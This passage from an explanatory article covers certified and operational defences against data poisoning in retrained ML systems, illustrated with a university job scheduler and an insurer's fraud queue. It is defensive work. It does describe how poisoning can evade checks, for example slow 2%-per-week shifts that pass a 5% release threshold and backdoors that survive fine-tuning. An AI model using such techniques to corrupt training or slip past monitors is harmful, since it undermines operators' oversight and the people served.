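where the minimum and maximum are over the samples that the attacker inserts or removes. If somebody floods the cluster in week 5 and the operators retrain after week 10, the attack has an earliness of 6 weeks and a duration of 1.

The attacker can insert or remove any number of samples but cannot falsify timestamps. A scheduler that records when each job arrives satisfies the timestamp assumption, provided its clock is secure.

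The defence, temporal aggregation, trains one new model per period on the data from the last $n$ periods only. The latest $k$ models then vote on each case $x$:

$$\arg\max_{y} \sum_{j=i-k+1}^{i} \mathbb{1}[f_j(x) = y]$$

where $i$ is the current period, $f_j$ is the model trained at the end of period $j$, and the sum counts the votes for label $y$.

Suppose the cluster has nine models ($k = 9$) that classify jobs as "short" or "long", and eight of them classify a certain job as "short". Each period's data go into two models ($n = 2$), so poison in one period can change two votes. Poison in two consecutive periods can change three, because one of the models uses data from both. In general, an attack of duration $\tau$ affects at most $\tau + n - 1$ models.

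| Consecutive periods poisoned | Votes that can change | Worst possible result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 to 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 to 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 to 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 to 5 |

An attack must last at least three periods to reverse this result, however many jobs the attacker submits. An attack that began in one of the last three periods also cannot reverse it, because it can have reached at most three models.

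Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 HuffPost headlines in 41 categories, published over 71 months. They retrained every month and measured how well the models classified the next month's headlines. The best single model, trained on the latest month alone, was right 54% of the time. With $n = 1$ and $k = 24$, temporal aggregation was slightly less accurate. For a sizeable share of the headlines, it guaranteed the right answer against attacks that began no more than 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted no more than 6 to 9 months.

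Training takes little extra computation, since operators who retrain regularly would build one new model per period anyway. Each prediction requires running $k$ models, but these can share most of their computation if only their final layers differ. The training algorithm must be deterministic, so that a period's clean data always produces the same model.

A more serious drawback is that the vote also slows the response to natural drift. If all 24 models agree and conditions then change permanently, the vote won't reflect the change until 13 new models have learned it, which takes more than a year of monthly retraining. Relying on older data can greatly reduce accuracy. A single model trained on the latest month classified 59% of world news headlines correctly, compared with 26% for one trained on the latest 12 months. For travel headlines, the 12-month model did better, with 62% correct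 compared with 52%, because it had more data and the subject changed less.

The guarantee does not protect against gradual poisoning that continues in every period. It may also fail where a model influences which data the system collects. If one week of poisoned data sends an insurer's investigator to the wrong queue for months, the records collected in those months will also differ from what they would have been, so the attack effectively lasts months rather than one week.

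### Attackers who adapt while the model learns

Some systems update after every sample, which lets an attacker watch the model and choose the next poisoned sample in response. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculate limits on the harm such an attacker can do. They assume the attacker sees everything, including the model's parameters, so the limits also hold for an attacker who sees less.

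In their setting, each new sample has the same fixed probability of being poisoned. The attacker can choose any poisoned sample within a permitted range and wants to raise some loss $\ell(\theta)$, which depends on the current parameters $\theta$. For any function $\lambda$ of the parameters, the long-run average loss is at most

$$\max_{\theta, \, z} \; \Big( \ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] - \lambda(\theta) \Big)$$

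where $z$ is the poisoned sample that the attacker has ready and $\theta'$ is the next set of parameters. In the long run, the rises and falls in $\lambda$ cancel out, so including its expected change leaves the average loss the same. That average cannot exceed the largest value the expression can take in a single step. The skill lies in finding a $\lambda$ that makes this largest value small.

The cluster offers a simple case. Honest jobs of one program average 10 minutes, the time limit is 200 minutes, and 5% of the program's jobs come from an attacker who wants the prediction $m$ to be as high as possible. After each job, the scheduler sets

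$$m' = (1 - \eta)\, m + \eta \times \text{the job's time}$$

With $\ell(m) = m$ and $\lambda(m) = m/\eta$, every term in the limit cancels except the expected time of the next job, which is at most $0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 200 = 19.5$ minutes. The prediction therefore cannot average more than 19.5 minutes in the long run, however the attacker times the jobs.

The prediction can be much higher for a while. If $\eta$ is 0.2, a single 200-minute job raises it from 10 minutes to 48. A smaller $\eta$ reduces such jumps but makes the model slower to follow real changes.

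Bose and colleagues calculate limits on the damage poisoning can do to estimates of averages and to linear classifiers, and leave deep networks to future work. They trained linear classifiers to tell pairs of image classes apart with 1% to 5% of the samples poisoned, and none of the three attacks they tried exceeded the calculated limit. They also applied the method to a linear model that predicts how helpful people find a language model's answers.

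Operators can use the limit to choose a learning rate and a regularisation strength, by minimising the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the limit. Giving the limit more weight makes the system safer but may lower its accuracy on clean data. The guarantee assumes that honest data always come from the same distribution, so it does not cover natural drift. It also assumes a fixed poisoning probability, so it does not cover a burst of poisoned data that fills the queue for one night.

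### Bounding every model that training could produce

Sosnin and colleagues' Abstract Gradient Training also works for neural networks. In its simplest form, it keeps a lower and an upper bound for each parameter, which start out equal. At every training step, it calculates the range of gradients that each sample could produce, given the current parameter ranges. It then widens the parameter ranges to allow for these gradients and the attacker's samples.

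If the attacker can replace up to $n$ of the $b$ samples in a batch with anything at all, the operators must clip each gradient to between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. For each parameter, the average gradient is then at most

$$\frac{1}{b} \Big( \text{sum of the } b - n \text{ largest upper values} + n\kappa \Big)$$

and a similar formula gives the lower limit.

Suppose the operators train on 1,000 jobs at a time with $\kappa = 1$, and an attacker can replace five of them. Each replacement changes a clipped gradient by at most 2, so the average changes by at most 0.01. At a learning rate of 0.1, this moves a parameter by at most 0.001 in one step, or 0.1 over 100 steps. The true ranges can be wider, because changing the parameters also changes the gradients of honest jobs in every later step.

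After training, the ranges contain every model that the permitted poisoning could have produced. If all the models in the ranges give the right answer for a case, no such poisoning can change that answer. If some give a wrong answer, the result is inconclusive, because the ranges also include models that no poison could produce. For example, the calculation lets the attacker replace a different set of jobs for each parameter, but a real attacker has to choose one set.

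The guarantee holds for one training run with the sample order, starting parameters and settings all fixed. The attacker may know all of these. Tracking the ranges usually less than doubles the running time. But the ranges can become too wide to be useful, and Sosnin and colleagues often needed large batches or few passes through the data to get meaningful guarantees. The results are weaker for classification into many classes than for predicting numbers or choosing between two classes. Tighter calculations exist, but they can take impractically long for large models.

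If the operators start each round of retraining from the previous round's parameters, they also have to start from its ranges, which then tend to widen from week to week. Training from scratch avoids this widening as long as the number of poisoned jobs in the training window stays within the limit.

### From single answers to the order of a queue

Wang and Feizi prove their guarantee for class labels, but a scheduler must put jobs in order. The operators could have the models vote on every pair of jobs, with "A before B" and "B before A" as the two labels. The proof then applies to each pair, but the winning labels may not form a consistent order. If three models rank the jobs as ABC, BCA and CAB, two put A before B, two put B before C, and two put C before A. The operators would need an extra rule to break such cycles, and the guarantee would not cover that rule.

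Bose and colleagues' limits apply to a long-run average, so they do little to constrain the order on any particular day. In the cluster example, the average prediction for 10-minute jobs stays below 20 minutes, but these jobs can still fall behind 20-minute ones right after the attacker's job finishes.

Differential privacy covers rankings, because the set $S$ in its definition can contain any outcomes, such as all the models that put a laboratory's jobs last. It limits the probability of such an outcome but doesn't rule it out, and the limit holds only for a small number of poisoned samples.

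Abstract Gradient Training could certify part of an order. If every model in the ranges predicts between 8 and 12 minutes for job A and between 18 and 25 for job B, no permitted poisoning can put B first. If the predictions for B start at 11 minutes instead, they overlap with those for A and the order is uncertain. On a cluster with many short jobs of similar length, the predictions for most neighbouring jobs in the queue would probably overlap. Sosnin and colleagues allow for guarantees about any property of the model that can be bounded over the ranges, but the specific tests they describe concern single predictions.

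## Protecting a retraining pipeline

Filters and certified defences leave gaps, so operators also need controls outside the training algorithm, from the arrival of a new batch of data to the deployment of the retrained model. Many of these controls appear in *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

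### Before new data reaches training

When a job finishes on the university's cluster, the scheduler can log the account that submitted it, along with the job's features and running time. NSA recommends keeping such provenance records in a signed, append-only ledger, so that nobody can change an entry without leaving a trace. If the database fails its certificate check when a training run starts, the operators should abort the run and audit the data. This protects the log against tampering but not against a user who submits a real job, because the ledger then holds an accurate record of a poisoned sample. If operators later suspect an account, though, they can use the ledger to find the rows that came from it.

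A cap limits how much of the training data one source can supply. If no account may contribute more than 1% of a week's 1,000 rows, an attacker who wants 50 poisoned jobs in the log needs five accounts. For ALEX, Schuster and colleagues discuss a similar rule that would block any user whose insertions do too much damage. They point out that an attacker could get around it by slowing down, mixing harmful requests with normal ones, or using another account. The rule would also be awkward to build, because an index usually has no information about which user sent a request.

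Capping each user's share of the whole log does little to protect rare cases. If a log of 1,000 jobs includes only nine honest runs of a certain program, one poisoned job makes up 10% of the data on that program but only 0.1% of the log. Capping each user's share within each program would help, but many programs have only one or two regular users, so the model would lose most of what it could learn about those programs.

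Operators can also quarantine new data before training on it. NSA recommends a version of this for Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots at known times. Research that NSA cites found that an attacker could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia by editing pages just before a snapshot. Freezing edits until reviewers have checked them forces the attacker to keep control of a page for longer. On the cluster, a two-week quarantine would stop a burst of jobs from a stolen account if the owner reported the theft in time. Without such a report, the delay would not make a poisoned job that looked ordinary on arrival any easier to detect.

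### Before the new model takes over

A trusted reference set keeps the attacker's jobs out of the release test. In GovCIO Media's *Air Force, Coast Guard Talk Data Security Efforts for AI Development*, an official describes a similar idea for training data, a "golden record" protected separately. On the cluster, the reference set could be jobs whose code and inputs the operators have stored. It can reveal damage only to the kinds of job it contains, and it slowly goes out of date. Adding newer jobs from the log keeps it current but gives the attacker a chance to get jobs into it.

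Operators can also run both models side by side for a week, with the old one still ordering the queue, to see which live decisions would change. On the cluster, every job eventually runs, so they can check both models' predictions afterwards. An insurer can't do this for claims that neither model would have investigated.

Agreement with the old model is weak evidence that a new model is clean if the old one is already poisoned. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that using one model to evaluate another is of little use unless the evaluator is sufficiently independent. Suppose the cluster's operators reject any new model that changes a program's predicted time by more than 5% from the previous week. An attacker who raises the prediction by 2% a week would pass every check and raise it by 67% in 26 weeks. Comparing each new model with a fixed one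 from six months earlier would expose the change, but it would also pick up six months of legitimate changes.

### Testing the order as well as the average

A poisoned model can pass a test of average accuracy and still put the wrong jobs first. Suppose the reference set has 1,000 jobs, and the old model's predictions are wrong by 10 minutes on average. Ten of the jobs run a rare program that takes 10 minutes, and the old model predicts their times exactly. It predicts 11 to 20 minutes for ten others and more than 30 minutes for the remaining 980.

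The training log contains nine honest jobs that ran the rare program. As in the earlier example, an attacker adds a 200-minute job that looks the same to the scheduler, and the prediction for that program rises to 29 minutes. The model's other predictions do not change.

| Measure | Result after retraining |
|---|---|
| Average error | 10.19 minutes, up from 10 |
| Pairs of jobs that swapped places | 100 of 499,500 (0.02%) |
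| Jobs from the old top ten still in the top ten | 0 |

If the cluster ran one job at a time, the ten short jobs would each start 155 minutes later. An operator who tested on a new sample of 1,000 jobs every week probably wouldn't notice the rise in average error. If individual errors had a standard deviation of 15 minutes, chance alone would typically move the average by about half a minute.

A score for agreement across the whole ranking would also miss the change, because so few pairs swapped places. The release test has to cover the part of the ranking where decisions are made and measure how far each program or department has moved. The top ten also changes in weeks without an attack. Operators can estimate how much change is normal by training several models on random samples of trusted data and comparing their top tens. If these usually share eight jobs, an overlap of zero is worth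 investigating.

### Limiting the harm from a bad release

A new model can start by handling a small share of the work, say 5% of jobs chosen at random. This limits the harm from a model that is bad for everyone, but it may not reveal a targeted attack. If the attacker targeted ten jobs, the chance that none of them falls in the trial is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%.

Operators who kept an earlier model can roll back to it, which quickly undoes harm that began with the latest release. But if the poisoned jobs are still in the log, the next retraining will bring the harm back. After a slow attack, last month's model may be poisoned too.

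A fixed fallback rule gives protection that no training data can change. For example, the cluster could start any job that has waited 24 hours, whatever its predicted time. Schuster and colleagues recommend that learned replacements for traditional systems keep limits on worst-case performance. The 24-hour rule would prevent endless waits but still let an attacker delay a job by most of a day. If the fallback is much slower than the learned system, an attacker might also try to trigger it on purpose.

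### Telling natural from induced drift

When a release test fails, operators have to work out whether real conditions have changed or someone has poisoned the data. NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual change is more likely to be natural drift, and abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. But a patient attacker can imitate gradual drift, and NSA's own examples of natural drift include a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, which could happen overnight.

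Operators may be unable to detect poisoning from the training data alone, so they need information from outside the log. In their taxonomy for NIST (2025), Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features unless one makes assumptions about the attack.

One source is independent measurement, which the cluster's operators could get by rerunning their stored reference jobs every week. If the university has bought faster processors, these jobs will finish sooner. If the model's prediction for a stored job rises from 10 minutes to 29 but the job still takes 10, the hardware isn't the cause. However, the operators can't tell from these reruns whether honest newcomers have started running the program with a slow setting that the scheduler does not read. That would be a real change, and the model should take it into account.

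If a system never examines low-ranked cases, operators can audit a random sample of them. Suppose an insurer investigates 100 randomly chosen low-ranked claims and finds no fraud. The fraud rate among such claims is then probably below 3%, because at 3% the chance of finding none would be $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%. An attacker cannot influence which claims are chosen, but the audit may still miss a small group of claims that the attacker has pushed down the list.

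Retraining a model with and without each data source shows which source caused a change. According to NIST, Nelson and colleagues, who also attacked the SpamBayes filter, proposed testing individual samples this way and excluding any that lowered the model's accuracy. For a ranking system, the test should also measure changes in the ranking order. Leaving out whole accounts makes sense because an account's poisoned samples may each have only a small effect.

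In the example with the rare program, retraining without the attacker's account lowers the prediction from 29 minutes to 10. If two accounts had each added a 200-minute job, the prediction would be about 45 minutes. Removing either account would lower it only to 29, so operators would have to remove both to see the full effect. Testing 200 accounts one at a time takes 200 extra training runs, while testing them in groups of ten and then checking each account in one suspicious group takes 30.

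The test shows whose jobs changed the model but not why they were submitted. Leaving out a large new department's jobs would also change the predictions, so someone still has to ask the account's owner what the jobs were for. NIST cites an impossibility result for defending against subpopulation poisoning, so operators should not expect these checks to settle every case.

### What caution costs

A quarantine or a failed release test leaves an older model in use. This may do no harm if conditions change uniformly. For instance, if new processors halve every running time, the old model still puts the jobs in the right order. It does worse when a new department submits programs that were absent from the model's training data.

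Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *NeurBench*, measured how learned query optimisers, which choose a database's plans, cope with natural drift. They describe the amount of drift between two distributions $P$ and $P'$ by

$$d = \frac{1}{2 \log 2} \Big[ D_{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + D_{KL}(P' \,\|\, M) \Big], \qquad D_{KL}(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{M(x)}$$

where $M$ is the average of the two distributions. If nothing has changed, $d$ is 0, and if the distributions do not overlap at all, it is 1. For a single feature, the measure rises slowly at first. If the share of long jobs on the cluster doubled from 10% to 20%, $d$ would be only about 0.014.

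Three optimisers trained on film data all chose slower plans when tested on versions of the data with increasing drift. One of them, Lero, ranks possible plans, and its score for placing the best plan among its top three fell from 0.646 to 0.478 at $d = 0.1$ and to 0.389 at $d = 0.5$. About two thirds of that drop had already occurred at the mildest drift tested.

Periodic retraining helped the learned optimisers regain their lead over PostgreSQL, the conventional database used for comparison. Zhao and colleagues recommend periodic retraining when drift is smooth and resources are sufficient. But they did not test poisoning, and an optimiser that adapts to whatever queries arrive could also adapt to an attacker's queries.

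Their experiments suggest two ways to retrain less often while losing less performance. One is to keep a conventional component in the system. Bao, an optimiser that only gives hints to PostgreSQL's own planner, had more consistent results under drift than Balsa, which builds whole plans itself. The other is to keep several models trained before the drift and choose between them for each query. A prototype that did this performed 15% better than PostgreSQL at $d = 0.5$ without retraining the optimisers. However, the part that chose between models had learned from results at that same level of drift. In three situations it had not seen, the improvement was at most 12%. These figures exclude the time spent planning queries.

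Defences also use energy. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured a defence that splits the training data between many models and takes a vote of their predictions. With 15 models, accuracy stayed at around 80%. The attack caused fewer than 1% of its intended errors when up to 15% of the data was poisoned, but 28% of them when 40% was poisoned. Using 500 models instead of 15 took over 200 watt-hours more energy, an increase of more than 10%, and accuracy fell to about 50%.

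Training 33 times as many models used little extra energy, probably because each one trained on much less data. The loss of accuracy was a more serious drawback. Although the research concerns cellular networks, Losada and colleagues trained the models on CIFAR-10 photographs on desktop computers. They compare two versions of the defence but give no energy figure for training without it, so we can't tell from their results how much energy it adds to ordinary training. They also warn that an attacker could work out which defence is running from its pattern of energy use.

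### Removing poison after discovery

Once operators discover an attack, they have to find the samples responsible. NIST describes a technique called poison forensics, which traces an attack detected in use back to malicious training samples. Operators need to have kept the training data to do this. They can then use the provenance ledger to find what else came from the same source.

The safest repair is to remove the poisoned samples and retrain, either from scratch or from a copy of the model saved before the first one arrived. Restoring an old copy of the dataset is simpler but discards everything honest users have contributed since. After a slow attack, operators may not know which copy is clean. With temporal aggregation, only the models trained on data from the poisoned periods need retraining.

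Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen samples without retraining the whole model. This is easy for a simple average. The ten jobs that ran the rare program took 290 minutes in total, and subtracting the attacker's 200-minute job leaves 90 minutes over nine jobs, which restores the prediction of 10 minutes. A neural network has no such total, because each sample also affected how the network learned from later ones. Practical methods therefore only approximate the result of retraining.

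Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested several machine unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. The methods failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning, even with a fairly large computing budget, and the researchers concluded that these methods currently offer limited benefit over retraining. Further training on clean data can also fail. NIST describes backdoors designed to survive fine-tuning of a network's last few layers on clean data.

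Even full retraining may not be enough if the poisoned model influenced which data the system collected. In the earlier example, an attacker's five fraudulent claims gave queue A two thirds of an insurer's fraud records, and so two thirds of the investigator's visits. After 500 more discoveries, deleting those five claims would lower A's expected share only from 66.7% to 66.3%. Almost all of the excess records are now genuine frauds, found because the system kept sending the investigator to A. The insurer would have to correct for the number of visits to each queue or collect new data through random audits.

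### Guidance and law

NIST's taxonomy describes attacks and defences but sets no requirements. It calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against and suggests access controls, data sanitisation, and checks on the data's origin and integrity. It reports that some sanitisation methods were ineffective against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers, and that most backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers.

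The NSA guidance is voluntary as well. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA encouraged defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. The NSA advises organisations to sanitise data before every training run and to revalidate a system whenever new data or user feedback enters the model. For a scheduler that retrains weekly, that means a full release test every week. The NSA also recommends removing statistically unusual samples before training, but automatic removal would delete many of the first examples of a natural change.

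Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to ensure an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or sets priorities for dispatching emergency services, but probably not a university's job scheduler. If a system continues to learn in use, its developers must also reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. The insurer's feedback loop carries this risk whether or not an attacker started it.

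An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Article 15 does not require specific controls against poisoning or set a poisoning rate that a system must withstand.
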